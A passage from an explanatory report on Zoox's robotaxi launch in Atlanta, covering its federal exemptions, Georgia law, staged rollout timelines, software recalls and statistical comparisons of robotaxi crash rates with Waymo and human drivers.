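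That would help Zoox, because its exemption expires in July 2028. The changes to the rules on defrosting, wiping and braking are furthest along, since NHTSA has already proposed them. If any of the eight rule changes is unfinished by July 2028, Zoox may need another exemption to keep deploying new vehicles.

Dropping the exemption process could also reduce supervision. Because Zoox's vehicle doesn't comply with federal safety standards, it needs an exemption, and NHTSA can attach reporting duties and operating limits to it. If the standards changed so that the vehicle complied, Zoox, like Waymo, wouldn't need an exemption. NHTSA could still investigate defects and order recalls, but it could no longer impose those conditions unless it replaced them with general rules.

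NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an engineering standards group, to gather data and help develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles. If the project takes the full three years, it will finish about a year after Zoox's exemption expires. The agency could therefore remove the old requirements for mirrors and brake pedals well before it has a test for the software that replaces the driver.

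A draft House bill published in May 2026 shows another way to fill the gap. It would require makers of automated commercial vehicles, the category that includes heavy lorries, to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones driven by people. It would not directly settle the rules for Zoox's passenger cars, and Baker Donelson reported that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled for now.

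### Which exemption covers the Atlanta rides

The commercial exemption almost certainly covers Zoox's rides in Atlanta, even though the passengers don't pay. The demonstration exemption expired on 4 August 2026, more than three months before the Atlanta launch. It also allowed driving only in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox's June 2025 request mentioned Austin and Miami as later destinations, but not Atlanta.

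It seems unlikely that NHTSA extended the demonstration exemption or issued a new one for Atlanta, because Zoox already had a broader permission covering the same vehicle. A company with a commercial exemption can still give free rides.

Neither Zoox nor NHTSA seems to have published an Operational Authorization that names Atlanta. The authorization may cover a type of road and set of conditions wherever Zoox operates, in which case Atlanta would not need its own document. NHTSA may also have approved the city separately in a letter that is hard to find. A general authorization might let Zoox start charging for rides in Atlanta without further approval from NHTSA, while a narrow one might cover only rides for employees and their guests.

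NHTSA's summary of the exemption doesn't limit it to one city, although Motor1 described it as being for Las Vegas, where Zoox planned to charge its first fares.

### What Georgia requires

A company with federal permission must still follow state law. The demonstration exemption required Zoox to follow state and local rules, and a company that meets every federal standard can still lack a state permit.

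Georgia's Senate Bill 219, passed in 2017, allows fully autonomous vehicles to drive without a human on board and doesn't require a driving licence for the software. The company has to insure and register the vehicle, which must be able to bring itself to a reasonably safe state if the automated driving system fails. The vehicle must also be certified to federal standards or have an exemption from them. If Zoox lost its federal exemption, it would probably also lose the right to run the robotaxi under Georgia law.

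Unlike California, Georgia doesn't require companies to get a series of driverless permits. This makes launching quicker, but no Georgia official has to decide that the software drives well enough before the cars carry passengers. NHTSA didn't set a standard the software had to meet either, so Zoox largely decided for itself that the cars were ready for Atlanta.

Zoox may also need its own for-hire licence to charge fares. Georgia evidently has a way for driverless taxis to operate commercially, since Waymo's cars already carry passengers in Atlanta. But those passengers book through Uber, an established ride-hailing company, while Zoox plans to use its own app. It's unclear whether Zoox has applied for a licence or whether state regulators think it needs one.

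Atlanta manages its kerbs and street closures, so it can affect where a Zoox picks people up and which roads are open. It is less clear how far the city could go in refusing the service or adding its own conditions. Residents who object to the cars would probably have more influence by raising their concerns with the state.

### How Nevada and California differ

Nevada approved paid rides quickly once the federal obstacle was gone. At the end of July, Zoox was still working to meet Nevada and California regulators' requirements, according to Smart Cities Dive. In August, it collected its first fares in Las Vegas. Zoox had already been giving free public rides there for almost a year, so Nevada's regulators had had time to become familiar with the service.

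California has been slower because Zoox needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, to operate the vehicle on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission, to run the passenger service.

Georgia's process looks simpler than California's, but Zoox has not offered public rides in Atlanta, so it may not begin charging fares there as quickly as it did in Las Vegas.

### Permissions for paid rides in Atlanta

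| Permission | Does Zoox have it? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commercial exemption | Yes, until 31 July 2028 | NHTSA's notice already does |
| Operational Authorization for driving in Atlanta | Probably, since the cars are already carrying people | A letter from NHTSA that names the city or covers any city |
| Federal permission to charge fares in Atlanta | The exemption allows fares, but the authorization may limit them | The same letter |
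| Georgia registration and insurance | Probably, because the law requires both before the cars drive | Confirmation from Zoox or the state |
| Georgia for-hire licence | Unclear whether Zoox needs one | A statement from state regulators |
| City approval | Unclear whether Zoox needs any | A statement from the city |

Zoox may not need any further permission to invite members of the public to ride as Explorers in 2027, provided that its Operational Authorization isn't limited to employees and their guests. Explorers ride free, so the company probably won't need a for-hire licence. In that case, the timing would depend mainly on when Zoox decides its cars and staff are ready.

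## Going from mapping a city to carrying the public

The wait for Explorers in Atlanta therefore depends mostly on how fast Zoox works through its own launch steps. Its announcements for different cities list these steps in much the same order. In San Diego and Houston, two of its newest locations, Zoox said it would map by hand, then test the software with its test fleet, then bring in the robotaxi, according to Just Auto. Zoox talks to local and state officials before running any vehicle in a new place, Rogerson reports in *Zoox to start testing robotaxis in Los Angeles*.

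### The seven stages

1. Manual mapping. Employees drive the test fleet by hand to make the map that the software later uses to work out where it is. Zoox also learns what is unusual about a city, which in Houston includes complicated service roads, awkward merges and heavy rain. It moves on when it considers the map complete, but it publishes no measure of completeness or accuracy. A passer-by sees a Toyota Highlander with sensors on it and can't tell how good the map is.

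2. Autonomous driving with a safety driver. Zoox wants to find out how the software copes with local drivers, weather and streets. Its test fleet covered more than 1 million miles before California approved the first robotaxi rides in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Zoox doesn't seem to have said how many supervised miles a new city needs. A Highlander that is driving itself looks much like one with an employee driving, so outsiders have to rely on Zoox to say when this stage starts.

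3. The robotaxi in a small area. Before the software drives without a person on board, it has to pass what Zoox calls "safety clearance". In the company's own account, reprinted as CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox predicts how many miles the cars will drive between collisions, injuries and deaths. The result must meet a target "significantly safer" than human drivers. Employees also monitor the finished software in the test cars before Zoox approves it for driverless use. As The Next Web pointed out, Zoox doesn't say how much safer "significantly" means. Once the robotaxi is on the road, Zoox can compare its performance with the prediction, which Qi Hommes told Axios the company did with a small fleet at first. Residents can finally check something for themselves, because the vehicle is easy to recognise.

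4. Rides for employees, families and friends. Passengers test things that an empty car can't, such as finding the pickup point, using the screens and calling support. Zoox began cautiously in Foster City, where it planned in 2023 to let full-time employees ride between its offices during business hours. It publishes no number of rides or failure rate that decides when to invite strangers. Outsiders can watch people get in and out, but the passengers all have some connection to the company, so their praise isn't worth much as evidence.

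5. Explorers. Zoox uses the early-rider stage to gather feedback before expanding the service, according to eWeek's *Amazon's Zoox Robotaxis Hit San Francisco Streets* (2025). The size of the fleet matters too. In San Francisco, Zoox planned to admit people from the waitlist as it added vehicles and enlarged the service area, according to *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco*. More than 500,000 people had joined its waitlist by March 2026, so most of them could expect a long wait. Zoox publishes no rule for when a city is ready to drop the waitlist. Outsiders can join it, time how long admission takes and read what Explorers write about their rides.

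6. Open public rides. Anyone with the app can request a car, so Zoox has to handle demand it doesn't control. In Las Vegas it started with five designated locations, according to AP News' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2025). It had about 50 vehicles in Las Vegas and San Francisco combined, most of them in Nevada, according to Fortune (2025). Zoox again gives no target for waiting times or reliability that must come before fares. This stage is the easiest to check, because a resident without an invitation can try to book a ride at different hours and note how often a car comes.

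7. Paid rides. Zoox finds out whether people who enjoyed a free ride will pay for the next one. The main conditions are legal and therefore public: the federal commercial exemption and any state licence for carrying passengers for money. Riders see the full fare before they book, so outsiders can compare it with the price of an ordinary taxi.

Zoox has therefore published a safety test for only one of these steps, the removal of the human driver, and has left out the number others would need to apply it. It is also unclear whether each new city gets its own clearance. The framework requires one before a safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, but doesn't list the opening of a city. Zoox does adjust its target to the mix of road speeds where the cars will drive, so it would presumably repeat the calculation before entering Atlanta. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for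 deciding when to deploy, and acknowledges that each new location brings new uncertainty and risk. Zoox could publish a similar list for its later stages without revealing much about its technology.

Zoox doesn't always keep the stages separate. In Las Vegas, it carried employees, then friends and family, and then anyone with the app, according to AP News, apparently without an Explorers stage. In Atlanta, the robotaxi's first publicly known drives and passenger rides came within days of each other.

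Zoox also repeats these stages when it adds destinations in a city where it already carries the public. It began testing at the Las Vegas airport with its test fleet in spring 2025. In March 2026 it said the robotaxi would soon start driving there, and it opened the airport service to passengers that September, nearly a year and a half after the first tests. Zoox also planned to take employees to events at two large Las Vegas venues before the public could book those trips. The first public rides in Atlanta may therefore not include the airport or the stadiums.

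### Atlanta's progress so far

Zoox announced its Atlanta testing on 20 May 2025. The city was its seventh test market, according to Axios' *Amazon's Zoox to begin testing self-driving cars in Atlanta* (2025). Zoox had probably already completed its "initial mapping phase" there, as TechCrunch's *Amazon's Zoox to start testing AVs in Atlanta, following Waymo* (2025) reports, citing what the company told TechCrunch that day. Insurance Journal also reported that a small number of test cars were already downtown. Electrek's *Zoox expands testing fleet to seventh US city*, however, says Zoox was about to start mapping.

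Zoox says it started operating in Atlanta in spring 2025, so the initial mapping can't have taken more than about three months. It probably covered only a small area. The test cars began downtown, but the robotaxi's first neighbourhoods lie north of there, so Zoox would have had to map those streets too.

Zoox was due to begin autonomous driving with safety drivers in summer 2025. It confirmed in its November 2026 announcement that it had done so, but the passage quoted by WSB-TV gives no date. If the driving started on schedule, Zoox had tested its software under supervision in Atlanta for roughly 14 to 17 months before the robotaxi arrived on 13 November 2026. The robotaxi arrived almost exactly 18 months after the testing announcement.

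The next stage is Explorers, which Zoox has promised for 2027 without giving a more specific date. It could start anywhere from seven weeks to more than thirteen months after the robotaxi's launch.

### How long other cities took

In Zoox's two most advanced cities, the test fleet arrived years before the robotaxi. The test fleet had been driving itself in San Francisco since 2017, and the robotaxi followed in November 2024, according to The Robot Report. In Las Vegas, the test fleet arrived in 2019, according to a Zoox company history (2026), and the robotaxi in June 2023. Zoox didn't unveil the robotaxi until 2020, so part of the wait in both cities was for the vehicle.

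The dates for Austin and Miami are less exact. Zoox has run its test fleet in both cities since mid-2024. On 24 March 2026 it said that the robotaxi would soon follow, and a week later *Zoox expands San Francisco and Las Vegas robotaxi service* (Awan, 2026) reported that deployment had begun. By 5 August the robotaxi was carrying passengers in both cities, according to *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (Reuters, 2026). The table assumes a start around 1 April.

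Las Vegas is the only city to have reached the last two stages. Free rides opened to the public there on 10 September 2025. Fares began on 10 August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported on 3 September that the airport service had started.

| Interval | Las Vegas | San Francisco | Austin and Miami | Atlanta |
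|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fleet to robotaxi | About 4 years (2019 to June 2023) | About 7 years (2017 to November 2024) | About 21 months (mid-2024 to April 2026) | 18 months (20 May 2025 to 13 November 2026) |
| Robotaxi to first riders from the public | 27 months (to 10 September 2025) | 12 months (to 18 November 2025) | Over 7 months, with none by mid-November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Explorers to open public rides | Apparently no Explorers stage | Over 12 months, still waiting in late November 2026 | Not started | Not started |
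| Open free rides to paid rides | 11 months (to 10 August 2026) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Paid rides to airport rides | Under 4 weeks (by 3 September 2026) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Zoox has become much faster at getting from test cars to the robotaxi. Atlanta took slightly less time than Austin and Miami.

There is less evidence that Zoox has become faster at opening its service to the public. It took 12 months in San Francisco, compared with 27 in Las Vegas, but San Francisco admitted only invited riders, while Las Vegas admitted everyone. Austin and Miami could still be faster than San Francisco if they open to Explorers before April 2027.

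Once a service is open, it can grow quickly. Zoox had carried more than 350,000 riders by 24 March 2026, and nearly 1 million by 5 August, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). That averages roughly 1,800 riders a day between the Las Vegas opening and March, and up to 4,800 a day after that.

### How well Zoox has kept to its dates

Zoox has fully met one of the five public targets below. The two targets for 2025 come from Electrek's report on the Atlanta announcement. *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco* gives the goal of removing the San Francisco waitlist, and *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) gives the target for fares. The plan for Austin and Miami comes from the March 2026 statement that CleanTechnica reprinted.

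| Zoox's plan | When Zoox gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public rides in Las Vegas in 2025 | May 2025 | Opened to everyone on 10 September 2025 |
| Public rides in San Francisco in 2025 | May 2025 | Opened on 18 November 2025, but only to invited riders |
| No waitlist in San Francisco by the end of 2026 | November 2025 | Still early riders only in late November 2026 |
| Fares in Las Vegas in early 2026 | December 2025 | Began on 10 August 2026 |
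| Explorers in Austin and Miami in 2026 | March 2026 | Both cities still at the testing stage on 13 November 2026 |

Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas ten days after its commercial exemption took effect, so the delay was mostly due to waiting for the exemption. Zoox had evidently prepared the payment system in advance, but it was optimistic to expect a decision by early 2026 on an application filed in late August 2025.

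Austin and Miami are harder to explain. In mid-November, Zoox still had about six weeks to open Explorers there on time, but it doesn't seem to have announced a date. One possible reason is a shortage of cars, since Zoox had to divide its small fleet among paying customers in Las Vegas, a San Francisco service area it planned to quadruple, and two new cities. The company may also have wanted more driving data after its July recall. Either problem could affect Atlanta too.

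Given this record, the 2027 plan for Explorers in Atlanta is reasonable but has a substantial chance of slipping into 2028. Zoox could also truthfully announce public rides in Atlanta next year while most residents who download the app remain on a waitlist, as happened in San Francisco.

### When anyone in Atlanta might be able to ride

The intervals from other cities give a rough range. If Atlanta matched San Francisco, Explorers would begin in November 2027, a year after the robotaxi arrived. Open public rides would start in late November 2028 at the earliest, because San Francisco's early-rider stage has already lasted more than a year. If Atlanta took 27 months, as Las Vegas did, everyone could ride from February 2029.

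Zoox has reasons to go faster this time. The commercial exemption lets it add vehicles much more freely, which should shorten waitlists. Its robotaxis have also driven more than 3 million miles, experience it lacked when it started in Las Vegas. An early-rider stage can also be short. Waymo admitted its first selected riders in Atlanta in May 2025 and launched more widely on 24 June, about five weeks later, judging by Insurance Journal and Liedtka (2025), in *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*.

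The fast case in the next table assumes that Explorers starts in mid-2027 and lasts six months. The six-month length is a guess because no Zoox city has yet moved from Explorers to open rides.

| Case | Explorers | Open public rides | Paid rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than any earlier city | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| San Francisco's pace | November 2027 | Late November 2028 at the earliest | At the same time or later |
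| Las Vegas's pace | No separate stage | February 2029 | January 2030 |

Open public rides will therefore probably begin between early 2028 and early 2029, more likely in the later half of that range, because Atlanta has to compete with other cities for cars and staff. Zoox told Axios that it planned to take its paid service to San Francisco, Austin and Miami next. It also has a presence in twelve locations, according to Just Auto, and several of the others will need robotaxis at about the same time as Atlanta.

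Paid rides should follow more quickly than they did in Las Vegas. Zoox no longer has to wait for federal permission to charge, so a January 2030 start is probably much too late. Zoox may still want a few months of free rides to fix problems, and Georgia may require a licence. That suggests paid rides will start between early 2028 and mid-2029. They could start sooner if Zoox charges people while it still has a waitlist, but it hasn't done this anywhere yet.

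These estimates rest on very few cases. Only Las Vegas has opened to everyone or charged a fare, and only San Francisco has had an Explorers programme. Both were development sites for a new vehicle, and for much of the time Zoox was testing there, it was in dispute with NHTSA over whether that vehicle was legal. Austin and Miami resemble Atlanta more closely, but so far they give only a minimum length for the wait.

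They are also the best places to look for an update. If Explorers opens in Austin or Miami in early 2027, Atlanta could plausibly follow by autumn. If both cities are still limited to employees and their guests next summer, Zoox will probably miss its 2027 date in Atlanta. If Zoox ends its San Francisco waitlist, that would give the first real measure of how long the Explorers stage lasts.

Zoox has a reason to hurry because the commercial exemption expires in July 2028. If the Atlanta launch moves at the pace of either San Francisco or Las Vegas, the service won't open to everyone until after that date.

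## Judging whether the cars are safe enough

Before they ride, Atlantans may want to know whether a Zoox drives at least as safely as a person. Federal permission doesn't show that it does, because NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* rests mainly on a finding about the vehicle's equipment. Zoox's own safety clearance doesn't show it either, because it rests on a prediction that, according to The Next Web, adds together the risks from the software, the vehicle and the way Zoox runs its fleet. Outsiders can check that prediction only by tracking what happens on the road.

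### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

The most useful measure of safety is the number of crashes per mile driven without a human driver. Miles with a safety driver are excluded because that person may have prevented a crash. Yearly crash totals are less useful because a growing fleet will usually have more crashes each year even if it is getting safer.

Researchers also have to choose which type of crash to compare. Minor bumps are common enough to study in a small fleet, but human drivers often don't report theirs. Fatal crashes matter most but are very rare. Researchers therefore often use crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

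A robotaxi's crash rate should be compared with the rate for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.44 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Atlanta where it drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would do better than people in Atlanta and worse than people in Phoenix.

The human and robotaxi crash rates also have to use the same units. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so the fair human figure is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In the US in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi with the lower number makes it look about 70 percent worse than it should.

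A small fleet can have few crashes in a year through luck. The rarer the type of crash, the more miles it takes to rule luck out.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first this covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In June 2025 the agency set a minimum level of property damage, similar to the ones states use for police reports. A drop in a company's reported crashes around that time could therefore be due to the new rule.

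The biggest omission is mileage, without which nobody can calculate a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but other companies don't. IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found more gaps in the reports for July 2021 to December 2024 (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). Companies had redacted at least part of nearly all the crash descriptions and blacked out some completely. Many records were duplicates, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. The reports also don't distinguish between remote staff who steer a car and those who only advise it, and they give the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people hurt.

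Zoox has to tell NHTSA more than this under its exemption. It also has to publish maps of the areas where its vehicles operate, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The maps should help researchers choose which streets to use when comparing Zoox's vehicles with human drivers, but researchers will also need to know how many miles the vehicles drove there. Zoox has published only occasional mileage totals for the whole company.

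### Zoox's miles, crashes and injuries

Zoox's robotaxis passed 1 million miles in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Sriram and Roy (2026) reported a total of nearly 2 million by late March 2026 in *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion*, and Axios reported more than 3 million by 5 August. The robotaxis averaged about 7,500 miles a day between those two reports. At that pace, the total would have been roughly 3.8 million when the robotaxi reached Atlanta.

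The best crash count for Zoox stops at the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues found 53 Zoox crashes in the federal reports and judged ten of them serious enough that a reasonable person might have told the police. The crashes that the researchers could identify as driverless all involved Waymo or Cruise, so nearly all 53 must have happened with a safety driver on board. The count therefore mostly covers Zoox's test fleet. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2025 and 2026, when the robotaxis drove most of their miles.

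In May 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into rear-end crashes after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. It concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Teoh and colleagues thought a Zoox vehicle was the likely main cause of only one of the ten crashes they studied. A rider who hits a car from behind tends to get the blame even if the car had no good reason to stop, and Teoh and colleagues were working from short descriptions written by the companies, while NHTSA had Zoox's braking data.

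Two crashes in spring 2025, one with minor injuries, led to recalls. No death appears in the NHTSA filings on Zoox's crashes and recalls.

### Five recalls since the start of 2025

Zoox owns all its vehicles and fixed each of these faults with a software update, so nobody had to take a car to a garage.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 258 | Braking hard without warning, for example when a motorcycle approached fast from behind | 7 November 2024 |
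| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Above 40 mph, wrongly predicting that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going | 17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Moving off without continuing to detect a person lying beside the vehicle | 21 May 2025 |
| 22 December 2025 | 332 | Crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions | 19 December 2025 |
| 16 July 2026 | 105 | Possibly failing to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes | 15 July 2026 |

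The July 2026 recall left out the test fleet, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026), while the previous three covered test cars and robotaxis together. The fall from 332 vehicles to 105 therefore doesn't mean the fleet shrank.

NHTSA's inquiry led to the braking recall. Zoox filed the recall four months after finishing the fix, according to the dates in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). The agency closed the inquiry later that month, partly because Zoox's data indicated that the update had solved the problem.

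The next recall followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. An empty robotaxi predicted that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the lane, and planned its path accordingly. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it, Carrier Management reported. Nobody was hurt. Zoox took all its driverless vehicles off the road, then returned them to slower routes two days later, after simulations indicated that the fault arose only above 40 mph. This is Zoox's own account, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect.

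A month later, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move. It didn't touch the fallen rider, whose minor injuries came from the first impact, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). This is probably the most worrying of the five faults. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Zoox kept its own driverless cars parked for 13 days while it fixed the software.

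Zoox reacted more slowly to the lane crossings. On 26 August 2025, a robotaxi took a right turn too wide and stopped partly in the oncoming lane. By early December, Zoox had found 62 unnecessary crossings, which it attributed to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and poor attempts to avoid blocking a junction. A first update in November solved only part of the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) mentions no pause in driving, and Zoox opened its Las Vegas service to the public two weeks after the first incident. None of the crossings caused a collision, so they wouldn't appear in crash statistics. Outsiders can't tell whether 62 is a lot without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

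The smoke recall began with an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard, stopped and then reversed with guidance from a remote tactician. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox numbered the recall 26-01, so it was the company's first of the year, and there doesn't seem to have been another by early December.

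The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because a company that looks hard for faults will find more of them. The dates are more useful, because they show that faults remained after Zoox's safety clearance. The April 2025 update passed, but the San Francisco crash three weeks later showed that the software could still lose track of a person on the ground. The May update also passed, and Zoox's vehicles kept crossing lane lines until December. The clearance process may have worked as designed both times, since a rare fault barely changes a figure for total risk. Software can therefore have a good overall figure and still have a dangerous fault.

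### How many miles it takes to be confident

If a fleet's true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. For a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate it would very probably have had one already.

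Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet needs to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a fatal crash. If Zoox's 105 robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 3.8 million miles a year and need about 65 years. The 100 miles is a reasonable assumption, since Zoox averaged 7,500 miles a day between March and August. That is about 70 miles per vehicle for 105 vehicles, and more if it had fewer vehicles for part of that time.

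Three million miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than 80 times that of human drivers. Even a fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, the number Zoox may add in a year, would need almost three years to drive 250 million miles.

The answer also depends on which human fatal-crash rate is used. In the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 vehicles were in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles driven on ordinary streets. With that rate, Zoox's fleet would need about 35 years, still far too long to be useful.

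Injury crashes allow a comparison with human drivers much sooner. On the same streets, human drivers had 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles (3 ÷ 1.49) without an injury crash to show that its rate was lower. Zoox's 105 vehicles could drive that in about six months. A fleet with injury crashes needs more miles, because the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one crash and 6.3 after two.

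| Injury crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.49 per million | Time for 105 cars at 100 miles a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million | 6 months |
| 1 | 3.2 million | 10 months |
| 2 | 4.2 million | 13 months |
| 5 | 7.1 million | 22 months |

Zoox's robotaxis have therefore already driven far enough for a first test. They had driven about 3.8 million miles by mid-November, and at that distance they would have passed with one injury crash but not with two. The e-scooter crash may count as an injury crash, depending on whether anyone would normally have reported it to the police. A full list of the robotaxis' injury crashes, with the exact mileage, would show whether they passed.

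Judging Atlanta on its own will take longer. If Zoox runs ten cars there at 100 miles a day each, they will need about five and a half years to cover 2 million miles. Using Waymo's much higher crash rate for human drivers in Atlanta cuts this to about 15 months, again assuming no injury crashes. The choice of human comparison can therefore affect the time needed as much as the size of the fleet does.

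### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has driven enough miles to support much firmer conclusions. Its own analysis and the July 2026 IIHS study, both of which left out freeways, found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, even though they calculated the rate for human drivers very differently.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
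| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same, without Atlanta |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82 percent | 81 percent |

Waymo counted every crash in its federal reports that allegedly injured someone, regardless of fault. It calculated the injury crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raised that rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. In September, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, which assumes one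 injured person per crash.

The improvement varied with the type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Many rear-end crashes are hard for Waymo to prevent because the other driver runs into its car.

In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles and had about seven injury crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 56. The cars had no crashes with serious injuries, which Waymo presents as a 100 percent reduction. That is weak evidence of safety, because average drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than average drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time.

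Teoh and colleagues tried to make the two sets of crash reports comparable by reading descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

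### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, even for the IIHS study, which is an obvious reason to question the results. Hiding an injury crash would be risky, because NHTSA can investigate and other people usually know about the crash. The mileage is harder to check, but Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold to cancel out an 82 percent reduction. Waymo also lets anyone download the data behind its results.

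The human rate is more open to argument. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, its 82 percent reduction would shrink to about 74 percent. A harsher check compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the 1.49 that IIHS found for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still about 55 percent lower, though the comparison is rough because the years and cities differ. The exact reduction is uncertain, but Waymo has the lower rate in each of these comparisons.

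Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human figures also come from city streets. The result may also not apply to snowy conditions, since none of the cities gets much snow.

The average human driver is also a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing robotaxis with that average helps show whether they make today's streets safer, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Zoox home needs a tougher comparison. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so this is a harder test than the average driver,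 but it still doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person.

Robotaxis also drive empty part of the time, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. About half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count had nobody on board, and their crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that crashes setting off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 percent. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This answers the objection well, although empty cars probably explain a small part of the fall in injuries.

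Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles. It has passed 250 million miles, but that is the minimum for a fleet with no fatal crashes, including those that other drivers cause. One fatal crash would raise the minimum to nearly 400 million.

### Why Waymo's result doesn't carry over to Zoox

Waymo has shown that software can drive on city streets with far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. This makes Zoox's goal more believable, but it doesn't show that Zoox has reached it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to new cities that Waymo enters.

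The two companies wrote their software separately, so it will make different mistakes. Cruise, for example, ran driverless cars in San Francisco during some of the same years as Waymo, but 35 percent of its reported crashes were serious enough that someone might have told the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise's driverless cars were also somewhat more likely to be the main cause of their crashes. These shares aren't crash rates, because Cruise's mileage isn't available, but they are a reason to judge each company's robotaxis separately.

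Zoox passengers face each other and their airbags are placed differently from Waymo's, so a crash that leaves someone unhurt in a Waymo could injure them in a Zoox, or the other way round. NHTSA's finding on crash protection gives some reassurance, but there have been too few serious crashes to check it against real crashes on the road.

Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Most of Zoox's driverless miles come from places such as the Las Vegas Strip and San Francisco, and its Atlanta service area is probably much smaller than Waymo's. Average crash rates also don't capture problems that rarely injure anyone, such as blocked roads. For a fair test in Atlanta, Zoox would need to publish its driverless miles there each month, along with every injury crash and a map of the streets it used.

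## Coping with Atlanta's floods, school buses and emergency scenes

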